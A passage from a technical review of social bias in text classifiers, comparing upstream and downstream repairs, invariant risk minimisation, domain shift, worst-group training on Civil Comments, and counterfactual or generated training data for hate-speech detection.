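One possible explanation is that WEAT's word lists did not match the words in the classifier tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching lists and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech. Mismatched words account for only part of the failure. Coreference tests check whether a program links "she" to "nurse", which is close to what WEAT measures. Hate speech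 detection depends on much more than such word associations, and the classifier learns most of the rest from labels.

### Repairs that partly survive fine-tuning

If a repair survived fine-tuning, one organisation could repair a model and everyone else could build on it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa twice. In the first round they trained it on one labelled dataset and reduced its reliance on identity terms with a penalty:

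loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²,

where φ(w) is the change in the classifier's output when identity term w is deleted, and α sets the size of the penalty. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

The datasets came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The figures below are differences in false positive rates, summed across identity terms in template sentences.

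| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no penalty | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, penalty in the first round | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with the penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Much of the improvement across datasets came from the additional training. The penalty lowered the total by a further 7.7 when both rounds used Gab, but by only 1.8 and 1.4 when the source changed, both no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On harmless sentences from the New York Times, the penalty in the first round lowered the false positive rate from 33% to 25% for the final Gab classifier and from 23% to 19% for the Stormfront one. Applying the penalty directly to the final dataset worked best on the templates in every case.

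Dialect was an exception, because direct repair failed to lower the false positive rate on tweets in African American English, which was 21.2% without any repair. A classifier repaired on another set of tweets had a rate of 18.8%. Jin and colleagues counted all these test tweets as harmless, so the true rates may be lower. Repairing several biases in one model gave mixed results, and one combination increased the bias on the templates.

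This kind of repair may work better than SentDebias because it teaches the model to ignore identity terms while it learns a similar task. It takes place before the final classifier is trained, but it still needs labelled examples. Steed and colleagues also see the result as support for their view that fine-tuning can overwrite earlier biases.

In more recent experiments with larger models, reducing bias before fine-tuning had only a small effect downstream. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. For Llama 3.1, the average gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from short descriptions.

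Before fine-tuning, the repair had closed 85% to 93% of the probability gap. Afterwards, the gap in error rates between men and women was only 4% to 11% smaller for income and employment. For credit risk, which had the smallest dataset, the gap nearly doubled for Llama but shrank for the other two models. Overall, 23 of 27 comparisons showed some improvement, so some of the repair's effect survived fine-tuning, but most of the gap remained. The texts were descriptions made from tables of personal data, so results might differ for reviews or comments.

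*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a repair learned on the base versions of Llama and Mistral also worked when added to their instruction-tuned versions. It concludes that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased too. That goes too far for classifiers, because labelled data can introduce bias into an unbiased model, as it did for RoBERTa without pretraining.

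### Repairing the model or the task data

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared upstream and downstream repair on about 400,000 Jigsaw comments labelled with the groups they mention. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For the upstream repair, they applied SentDebias before fine-tuning. For the downstream repair, they added copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, so that "Muslim", "Christian" and "Jewish" each appeared in otherwise identical sentences.

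These gaps are averages of their results over the three models and over gender, race and religion. The averages use 0.009 for one baseline value printed as 0.09, because 0.009 is consistent with their other results.

| Repair | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | 0.017 |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 1.3 points | 4.4 points | 0.012 |
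| Swapped comments in the training data | 0.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.002 |

Swapping groups in the training data reduced the true positive gap by about three-quarters without lowering overall AUC. But the researchers made the test set by swapping groups in the same way, which favours this method. Training on such pairs directly pushes a classifier to score them alike. The result does not show how large the gaps would be on ordinary comments, where people write about different groups in different contexts.

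The results were closer when Arzaghi and colleagues added copies of their training examples with the gender changed. Averaged over the three models, this reduced the gap in error rates for income and employment by about 6%, compared with 8% for their upstream repair. So repairing task data doesn't always work better than repairing upstream, and the difference depends on the type of repair as well as the stage.

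### Different measures and small samples

The choice of bias measure explains some of the disagreement. Elsafoury and colleagues compared three measures of upstream bias with the classifiers' gaps. CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to similar alternatives, correlated positively with the gaps. SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences, correlated negatively, and the third measure gave inconsistent results. They conclude that upstream bias is associated with unfairness, but the SEAT results alone would support the opposite conclusion. The CrowS-Pairs correlation also disappeared when they used the original test comments without swaps.

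The choice of text for measuring upstream bias also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with classifier bias when both used the same dataset. When the upstream measurement used WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in classifier bias (r² = 0.025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat "bias" as a family of measurements that depend on context.

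Many of the correlations also rest on very few cases. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on *Bias in Bios* and found that some upstream measures correlated strongly with classifier bias and others more weakly. With five models, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 0.88. Elsafoury and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.995 between bias in the task data and gaps in the classifier, but each uses only three points, one each for gender, race and religion, which raises the threshold to 0.997. The experiments that changed a model or its data and retrained it are therefore better evidence than these correlations.

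### Classifiers with no task data

Another possible explanation for the small effect of upstream bias is that fine-tuning on many labeled examples overrides what the model learned before. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on about 130,000 comments and 400,000 biographies. If this explanation is right, upstream bias should matter much more when a developer only prompts a language model.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found results that fit this explanation. They tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral on WinoBias and calculated, for each of 40 occupations, how much more often a model chose it for "he" than for "she". They did this in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers and by asking a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model.

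This correlation is much higher than those for fine-tuned classifiers, but a high correlation is easier to get here because both measurements use the same sentences, model and definition of bias. *Choose Your Lenses* shows how much this can matter. The published zero-shot results for Mistral are identical to those for the smaller Llama model in every column, which is probably a copying error. The task is coreference, so the result may not carry over to classifying comments or reviews.

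Bias can shrink even when the correlation remains high. Prompting the larger Llama model reduced the average difference between "he" and "she" from 22 percentage points to 10. Most of the remaining difference came from ambiguous sentences, and it was less than 3 points when the grammar allowed only one answer. For the smaller Llama model, adding 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, focused on the most biased occupations, reduced the difference from 28 points to 15, but the correlation was still 0.91. The biases weakened but kept their direction in ambiguous sentences, while they often reversed in unambiguous ones.

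Instruction training did not remove the pattern either. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral and Falcon, and found that the bias in the two versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 41 to 34 points for Mistral and from 31 to 29 for Falcon. The researchers make no claim about cause, but when a model has only been prompted, there are no labelled task examples that could have caused the bias. Hy4 was also only prompted, and it missed more hate against women than against other groups.

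Prompts can change such biases, but not predictably. Sivakumar and colleagues told the models that the stereotypes were reversed, for example that all drummers are women. This reversed the pattern in both Llama models and in Mistral, but Falcon kept its original pattern, with a correlation of 0.87. Fine-tuning the model on labelled examples is a more dependable fix, but those examples may introduce their own biases.

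## Training on text from another domain

Labelled examples can give a classifier a bias that its pretrained model did not have, so one remedy is to change the mix of examples. A domain is a source or type of text, such as news comments, encyclopedia articles or product reviews. A word that signals abuse in one domain may be harmless in another, so developers can add text from a domain that lacks the harmful link between word and label. They can also train on several domains and penalise the classifier for using any link that is stronger in some domains than in others.

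### Passages from Wikipedia articles

Dixon and colleagues added text from Wikipedia articles to their training data to repair their toxicity classifier. Their original 127,820 comments, from Wikipedia's discussion pages, contained few harmless uses of words such as "gay", and paying raters to find more would have been expensive because such comments were rare. Wikipedia's articles use the same words in neutral sentences. The researchers took 4,620 passages from articles and assumed that all of them were non-toxic. They labelled 1,000 as a check and found that 99.5% were.

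The researchers also balanced each length band separately when adding passages, because toxic comments tend to be short and the neural network was sensitive to length. Adding only long passages might have taught the network that "gay" is harmless in long texts, which would not help with a sentence like "I am a gay man".

They trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages. They trained each version ten times because training results vary by chance.

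| | Comments only | With random passages | With chosen passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on real comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of false positive gaps | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false negative gaps | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Sum of gaps in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

Each of the last three rows gives the sum of the gaps between each identity term's figure and the overall figure. The scale of these sums is unclear, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The chosen passages cut the total for false positives by 29%, while the random ones raised it slightly. AUC on real comments hardly changed, so the repair did little or no harm to general quality.

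Adding only harmless text could have made the classifier miss more abuse that mentions the groups. The total for false negatives fell by 16%, but it measures how much the terms differ from one another, so it would not change if the classifier missed more abuse about every group equally. False positive rates still varied a good deal between terms after the repair.

### How many passages a word needs

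The number of passages needed for a word follows from the counts in the original comments. Let N be the number of comments, π the share that are toxic, a the word's share among toxic comments and s its share among all comments. There are then aπN toxic comments with the word and sN comments with the word altogether. After a developer adds k harmless passages containing the word, the toxic share among texts with the word should equal the overall toxic share:

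aπN / (sN + k) = π, which gives k = N(a − s).

The toxic share cancels out of the calculation, which gives 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005) ≈ 3,200 passages for "gay". It gives about 770 for "homosexual", 310 for "queer", 260 for "white", 130 each for "black" and "muslim", and 80 for "lesbian". With two smaller entries, the total for the over-represented words in the published count is about 4,900, close to the 4,620 passages that Dixon and colleagues added. The two totals can differ slightly because the published shares are rounded and one passage can contain several of the words.

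The formula also suggests why the random passages failed. They could help only if they contained the right words, and most encyclopedia passages do not mention gay people.

### Encyclopedia style

About 640 of the original comments contain the word "gay". Adding 3,200 article passages means that about five-sixths of the training texts with the word come from an encyclopedia, but roughly 58% of the comments with it are still toxic. A classifier that can distinguish articles from comments could therefore learn to treat "gay" as harmless in encyclopedic prose and as a sign of abuse everywhere else. Training would favor this because it fits the labels better than ignoring the word does.

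The comparison with the control model rules out the possibility that any encyclopedia text would reduce the bias, whatever words it contains. It does not show what the repaired model learned, because the chosen passages have both the encyclopedic style and the identity terms. However, the bias also fell on template sentences such as "I am a gay man", which do not read like an encyclopedia article, so at least part of what the network learned from the articles carried over to other text.

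The remaining bias could mean that the classifier had also learned to recognise the style, or simply that the repair was too weak. Error rates on real, acceptable comments containing "gay" would help to distinguish these explanations. Dixon and colleagues report error rates by term only for the templates, and Sen and colleagues found that an improvement on templates may not extend to real text.

### Invariant risk minimisation

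The second strategy needs no list of identity terms. It needs training text in several sets, between which the harmful link varies in strength. Ordinary training pools the sets and minimises the total error, so it will use any link that helps on the whole. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a penalty for links that are not equally reliable in every set. The practical version of the method minimises

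Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ is the classifier's raw score, before it becomes a probability, and Rₑ is the average loss on training set e, which rises as the predictions get worse. The dummy factor w stretches or shrinks all the scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The classifier is underconfident on a set if stretching the scores would lower the loss there, and overconfident if shrinking them would. The slope of the loss with respect to w is zero in every set only when the scores need no stretching or shrinking in any of them.

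Adragna and colleagues tested IRM on news comments from the Civil Comments collection. They built two training sets in which labeling a comment toxic if it mentioned a particular group, and non-toxic otherwise, was right 80% and 90% of the time. In the test set, the same rule was right only 10% of the time. In every set, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group.

A short calculation shows how the penalty works here. Over both training sets the rule is right 85% of the time, so a classifier that uses nothing else would do best in ordinary training by giving its answer a probability of 0.85. That is too confident for the first set and too cautious for the second. With p for the rule's accuracy in a set, the slope is

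ln(0.85/0.15) × (0.85 − p),

or 0.087 in the first set and −0.087 in the second. The squares add up to 0.015. Compared with guessing, the rule lowers the combined loss of the two sets by about 0.54. With λ at 100, the lowest value in the range that the researchers considered, the penalty is 1.5, so using the rule at this strength no longer pays. A clue that was right 75% of the time in both sets would incur no penalty at all.

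### Results when the link reverses

Adragna and colleagues used a pretrained model to turn each comment into an embedding, then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, with and without the penalty. In this table, "familiar comments" are comments held back from the two training sets. The equalised-odds distance is the average of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates, measured on the test set with the reversed link.

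| Group mentioned | Accuracy on familiar comments: ordinary, IRM | Accuracy on test set: ordinary, IRM | Equalised-odds distance: ordinary, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3%, 80.6% | 48.2%, 58.1% | 49.6, 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7%, 81.1% | 48.6%, 57.0% | 48.8, 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4%, 78.7% | 55.7%, 60.5% | 38.2, 23.6 |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 83.0%, 80.3% | 63.0%, 62.5% | 26.9, 25.0 |

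IRM substantially reduced the bias for three of the four groups. To check whether the penalty was responsible, the researchers gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether a comment mentioned the group. For comments about Black people, this lowered the ordinary classifier's test accuracy from 48.2% to 38.8%, but the IRM classifier's only from 58.1% to 56.0%. The IRM classifier was evidently relying much less on whether a comment mentioned the group.

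It was still a poor classifier. Half the test comments are toxic, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a classifier that did not rely on the harmful link between a group and toxicity could reach 80%. The test is also extreme because it reverses the link found in the training text. On a real website the link may be weaker than in training, but it will seldom reverse. The less it changes, the less IRM can help, and the penalty already lowered accuracy on familiar comments by 3 to 6 points.

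The researchers drew all three sets from one collection and created the differences between them by choosing which comments went into each. They suggest that forums on different subjects within a large site such as Reddit could serve as natural training sets, but they did not try this.

They also chose the training settings, including λ, partly by accuracy on the test set. The ordinary classifier had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a developer with no labelled text from the new domain cannot choose λ this way and may get a worse result.

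### What the classifier relied on instead

IRM keeps whatever is equally reliable in all the training sets, whether or not it has anything to do with abuse. Adragna and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned to judge comments by length. To test this, they replaced the comment embeddings with simpler ones built from word embeddings. One version added the word embeddings together, so longer comments tended to get larger numbers. The other averaged them, which removes most of the information about length.

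With the sums, IRM had an accuracy of 62.3% on the test set, averaged over the four groups. With the averages, its accuracy was 50.0% on both the test set and familiar comments, so it had learned nothing useful. Ordinary training on the averages gave an accuracy of 85.1% on familiar comments and 12.0% on the test set, close to the 10% expected from a classifier that uses only the group.

The researchers conclude that length was the feature IRM had kept. That is plausible, since toxic comments in the Wikipedia data are also shorter. But an average of word embeddings still carries information about insults, which ought to signal toxicity in every set. IRM did not use that information, which suggests that training may also have gone wrong, and larger numbers may be easier to train on.

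A classifier that judges by length would be unreliable on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. It might also misclassify short, harmless comments on any site. The bias against one group would be smaller, but the classifier would be less fair to people who write briefly.

### Training sets that are too similar or too different

Later tests of IRM on the same comments were less favourable. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on Civil Comments and measured accuracy in four groups: toxic and acceptable comments that do or do not mention Black people. They divided the training comments into two sets. Each got half of the comments that fit the usual pattern, but one got twice as many of the exceptions as the other. These are the accuracies in the worst group:

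| Training method | Original labels | 10% of training labels flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2% | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| IRM | 60.3% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| V-REx | 64.5% | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.3% | 60.2% | 52.2% |

V-REx, a method related to IRM, penalises differences in loss between the training sets. Group DRO, which prioritises whichever set currently has the highest loss, did best with the original labels. IRM did worst throughout. When the researchers used the four groups as training sets, all the methods were within 3 points of one another on the original labels.

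The main difference from the earlier experiment is probably how much the training sets differ. Adragna and colleagues made the rule 10 points more reliable in one set than in the other. Qiao and Low report a difference of less than 2 points for two image datasets they divided in the same way, and suggest that this may be too small for IRM to detect an unstable link. The type of classifier may also matter. Adragna and colleagues chose a simple one because they expected it to learn the false rule more easily, and so to benefit more from the penalty.

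Wrong labels should in theory make IRM more useful. Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier with so many inputs that it can memorise every exception to the rule it has learned. Suppose there are 1,000 training texts and a shortcut is right for 90% of them. With perfect labels, a classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise 100 exceptions, and one that uses the true pattern has to memorise none. If a random 25% of the labels are flipped, the counts rise to 300 and 250. The shortcut's disadvantage falls from 100 exceptions to 50, so training is more likely to produce a classifier that uses it.

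IRM discourages memorising. In a test with coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and 25% of the labels were wrong, it was 73.2% accurate, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training. It had no such advantage on real comments with flipped labels. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining shortens the training a model needs, which leaves less time for memorising. They also expect text from more domains to help even ordinary training, because many separate shortcuts are harder to learn than one pattern that works everywhere. If this hypothesis is right, it is a reason to simply add varied text.

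Training sets can also differ too much for IRM. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, give the example of forums for different ethnic communities, where some expressions, such as reclaimed slurs, have a particular meaning within one community. IRM would discard these expressions as unreliable, which the researchers expect would make hate-speech detection worse. They propose grouping similar domains and applying the penalty only within each group, which produces a separate classifier for each group. With 24 artificial training sets, this gave them more choice in how to balance accuracy and equal performance, and in one setting it appeared to improve both. They did not test the method on text.

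### Whether fairness carries over

A developer may manage to equalise error rates on the text at hand and then use the classifier somewhere else. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when the equality survives. Write V for the input, Y for the true label, A for the group and S for the domain, which is 0 for the old one and 1 for the new. The equalised-odds gap stays the same if

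P(V | Y, A, S = 0) = P(V | Y, A, S = 1).

For a toxicity classifier, this means that acceptable comments about Muslims must be the same sort of text in both domains, and so must toxic comments about Muslims. The same must hold for every other group. A group's false positive rate depends only on the acceptable comments about that group, so if those comments are alike in both domains, the rate is too.

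A website can have more abuse than the training data, or more comments about Muslims, and still meet the condition, so these changes don't affect the gap. The condition fails if acceptable comments about Muslims differ in content between the two domains, for example, if those on Wikipedia's discussion pages concern the wording of an article and those on a news site concern an election. The gap can then grow or shrink.

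*Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) derives an upper limit on the equal-opportunity gap in a new domain. The limit depends partly on how differently the model represents negative cases from the minority group in the original and new domains. In the experiments, the gap in the new domain was smaller when these representations were similar, and the calculated limit was then close to the observed gap. Equalising results between men and women also made them somewhat more equal between races.

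Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models, not text classifiers. The first identified skin conditions from photographs and was trained on 12,024 American cases. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other American cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian cases differed in the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the photographs, so none of the theoretical guarantees applied.

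The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit. They then adjusted the predictions to equalise the error rates by age in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the gap to 11.4 points.

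A likely reason is that the original model's bias differed between the two kinds of unit. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour that suited the general units would have been wrong in the cardiac units. A toxicity classifier could have the same problem if it flags too many comments about a group on one site and too few on another.

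Repairs to text classifiers can also weaken when the text comes from a new source, as Jin and colleagues found with posts from Gab and Stormfront. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used. Their statistical tests can then help show whether the mix of people, the labels or the inputs have changed, but they can easily miss a change when there are few examples.

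### The worst groups in Civil Comments

Much of the recent research uses the version of Civil Comments in WILDS, a set of benchmarks for distribution shift. This version combines eight identities with the two labels to make 16 groups, such as acceptable comments that mention Muslims, and reports a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The result shows whether the classifier still relies on correlations that hold for most comments but fail for some groups. It doesn't measure performance on a new domain, because the training and test comments come from the same source.

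Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare ordinary training with eleven other methods. These are some of their figures:

| Training method | Worst group | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| JTT, which trains again with extra weight on its first mistakes | 69.3% | 91.1% |
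| CnC | 68.9% | 81.7% |
| POTER, the researchers' own method | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| LEIA | 72.9% | 90.9% |

Ten of the eleven methods raised the worst group's accuracy to between 68.7% and 72.9%. With LEIA, the best of them, the classifier makes about 12 more mistakes per 1,000 comments overall but 143 fewer per 1,000 in the worst group, where it still misclassifies more than a quarter of comments. The table does not identify the worst group for any method, so the improvement could mean either that fewer acceptable comments are wrongly flagged or that fewer toxic ones are missed.

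Most of these methods change how much each training comment counts. POTER starts with a small reference set whose groups are known, and gives more weight there to the ones that contradict the shortcut, such as acceptable comments about a group that people often insult. It then calculates how much work it would take to reshape the training data into the reference set. Each training comment i gets a value fᵢ, which is high if more comments like it would increase that work. Its weight is

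wᵢ = e^(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−fⱼ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. This resembles adding harmless passages about gay people, except that the extra influence goes to comments already in the collection. The classifier therefore has no foreign style to learn.

Reweighting can also amplify the raters' errors. A method that gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong will also give extra weight to mislabeled comments, because a correct prediction on those counts as a mistake. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in a set of bird photographs, Group DRO's accuracy in the worst group fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and POTER's fell from 90.9% to 85.3%. They did not repeat this with comments, where labeling errors may be concentrated in certain groups, as they seem to be for tweets in African American English.

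*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a still lower worst-group accuracy. Its classifier was right about only 44.0% of the acceptable comments that mention Black people and wrongly flagged the other 56%. It was right about 60.1% of the acceptable comments that mention Muslims. The run took about a minute on a desktop workstation, so the classifier was probably much simpler than a fine-tuned BERT model.

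### Finding the groups automatically

Most of these methods need identity labels for at least some comments. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this by having a language model propose possible shortcuts as short programs, each of which checks whether a text has some feature. They keep the features that are linked to a label and that the classifier relies on, use them to form balanced groups, and retrain only the classifier's last layer on those groups.

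The worst group's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on all comments fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. In earlier work, a version of the same last-layer method that uses human identity labels reached 70.1% on the worst group, so the automatic groups worked about as well. RoBERTa usually outperforms BERT, but its worst-group accuracy started lower here, which suggests that better pretraining does not by itself weaken the link between identity and toxicity.

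The search found features for six of the eight identities and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the individual words most closely tied to a label found only insults and none of the identities. A developer who looks only for the strongest links may therefore overlook the harmful ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a training method that combines the main classifier with a small one given only the shortcuts. With this method, their features led the classifier to wrongly flag fewer acceptable comments about each of the eight identities than the simpler word list did, but to miss more toxic comments about each. Its lowest group accuracy was 3.4 points below that of the word list.

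### Reviews

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on two collections of film reviews, which are similar to product reviews. They could test 13 of the features the search found, and the classifier did not depend on any of them. Accuracy stayed at about 92% after they rebalanced one collection by these features. The features were mostly words that express an opinion, which a sentiment classifier is supposed to use. The researchers did not compare results for any social groups.

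A developer who trains a classifier on book reviews and tests it on kitchenware reviews learns how well it handles new vocabulary, but this test alone would not measure social bias either. To measure bias, the developer would also have to compare the classifier's errors by group in both product categories, for example by the reviewer's gender, as Thelwall did for hotels and restaurants.

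## Hate-speech classifiers trained on synthetic text

When developers cannot find enough harmless text about a group, they can have people edit existing examples, or use a language model to rewrite them or generate new ones. This lets developers control which words appear with which label. Most experiments with these methods report whether accuracy or F1 rose, but fewer report whether the classifier stopped flagging harmless mentions of a group.

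### Small edits by people

An editor can turn a sexist tweet into an acceptable one by changing a word or two. The rest of the tweet stays the same, so the pair shows a classifier what made the original sexist. Sen and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with and without such edits. Experts wrote the edits for hate speech, and crowd workers wrote those for sexism. The classifiers were tested on HateCheck and on real tweets that contained identity terms or gendered words. In each cell, the first figure is for training on original examples only, and the second is for training that included edits.

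| Task and test text | F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real tweets | 0.60, 0.65 | 36%, 43% | 44%, 24% |
| Sexism, real tweets | 0.57, 0.65 | 16%, 37% | 64%, 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67, 0.88 | 24%, 8% | 35%, 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49, 0.53 | 32%, 49% | 57%, 41% |

F1 rose in all four rows, but false positives rose in three of them. On the real tweets, the hate-speech classifier caught about 125 more of the 625 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 60 more of the 865 harmless ones. The sexism classifier caught about 365 more sexist tweets and wrongly flagged about 220 more acceptable ones.

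The classifiers flagged more tweets overall, but they also got better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. The gap between the shares of hateful and harmless tweets flagged grew from 20 percentage points to 33. For sexism it grew from 20 to 30. A higher cut-off for flagging might therefore have kept part of the gain without the extra false positives.

### Why an edit can make an identity term look worse

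The effect of an edit depends on which word the editor changes. In a bag-of-words classifier, each training step changes the weight of a word in the text by an amount proportional to

label − score,

where the label is 1 for sexist text and 0 for acceptable text. Suppose a sexist sentence currently scores s and its acceptable edit scores s′. A word that appears in both gets a total change of (1 − s) + (0 − s′) = 1 − s − s′, which is zero if both sentences score 0.5. A word that appears only in the sexist version gets 1 − s, which is always positive. Training on the pair therefore shifts weight onto whatever the editor took out.

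If the editor changes "women can't drive" to "some people can't drive", the weight of "women" goes up, whereas changing it to "women can drive" raises the weight of "can't" and leaves "women" unaffected. BERT is more complicated, but training on the same pairs rewards it for relying on the same words.

Sen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data in which a fifth of the examples were edits of different types. Some edits changed the words that express hate or sexism directly, such as gendered words, and others made general changes such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, the direct edits led to the most false positives for both hate speech and sexism. For hate speech, a mixture of the two types reduced false positives without lowering F1.

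Another weakness of the sexism data was that it contained only edits that made sexist text acceptable. If many of these edits removed a gendered word, they added few harmless uses of such words to the acceptable half of the training set. The share of sexist examples also rose from 44% to 50%, which would make any classifier slightly more likely to flag text as sexist.

The exception in the table is the hate-speech classifier on HateCheck, where false positives fell by two-thirds. Among the cases it newly got right, the researchers found positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed words that express emotion, BERT may have learned from them to recognise affection. That explanation fits HateCheck's short, clear sentences better than real tweets, which often mention a group without expressing love or hatred for it. A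 bag-of-words classifier trained on the same edits had a higher false positive rate on HateCheck (50%, up from 45%), perhaps because it cannot connect "adore" with similar words in the edits.

### Rewriting a text for another group

A developer can also change the group named in a comment and keep the label, as Elsafoury and colleagues did by adding swapped copies of the Jigsaw comments. The group's name then no longer helps to predict the label. Simply replacing the name often produces odd sentences, so *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* used Google's language model PaLM to do the rewriting. PaLM could turn "My Muslim friend went to mosque" into "My Hindu friend went to temple".

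They used the rewritten texts to train the small model described earlier, which combines the scores of three existing classifiers. They first trained a version without the rewrites and measured its average score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe texts. They then trained a second version on the rewrites, with more examples from the groups that the first version had treated worst.

The researchers calculated the variance of the scores within each set of texts that differ only in the group, then averaged the variances over the sets. For hate, this average fell by 66.2%. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread between groups fell by about 42%. A measure that combines precision and recall over all cut-offs fell by 1.8% on the original test set and rose by about 14% on a test set balanced across groups.

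The average hate scores for safe texts also fell and became more equal. The score of a request for advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. A request for hateful propaganda about Black people rose from 0.12 to 0.86, so the model did not simply lower every score. But the researchers report no false positive rates, so the number of harmless texts above a given cut-off is unknown. They also built the balanced test set by the same kind of rewriting, which favours a model trained on rewrites. Some texts cannot be rewritten faithfully, because a stereotype about one group may make no sense for another.

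### Using a translation to correct a label

Language models can also help correct the labels of real text. As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic, giving it four example translations. They relabelled a tweet as harmless whenever a classifier judged its translation harmless. In a collection of 86,000 tweets, they relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, or 12%. Three of the researchers read 50 of the relabelled tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes.

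They then retrained RoBERTa on the corrected labels. For comparison, they had also trained it on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier model to classify.

| Training data | False positives, African American English | Tweets by African Americans flagged | Tweets by white people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Hardest third, original labels | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
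| All tweets, corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. When trained on the corrected labels, the classifier flagged African Americans' tweets 1.53 times as often as white people's, down from 1.74. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives for the dialect but raised the ratio slightly, to 1.84. Training on the corrected labels lowered F1 on the original test labels from 92.3% to 91.6%, but the classifier may not have gotten worse, because the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels.

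Changing toxic labels to harmless ones at random would also make a classifier flag the dialect less often. The best evidence that the translations picked out the right tweets is therefore the researchers' reading of only 50 of them. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and can add toxic language. They would prefer human translations and raters who speak the dialect.

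### New examples from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Generating posts from scratch could produce far more text than editing existing ones. A developer typically fine-tunes a language model on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled posts, has it write new ones for each label, and removes those that look wrong. Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, used this method with GPT-2 on four collections of social media posts. They started with 500 or 2,000 real examples, added 2,000 generated ones, and trained each classifier ten times.

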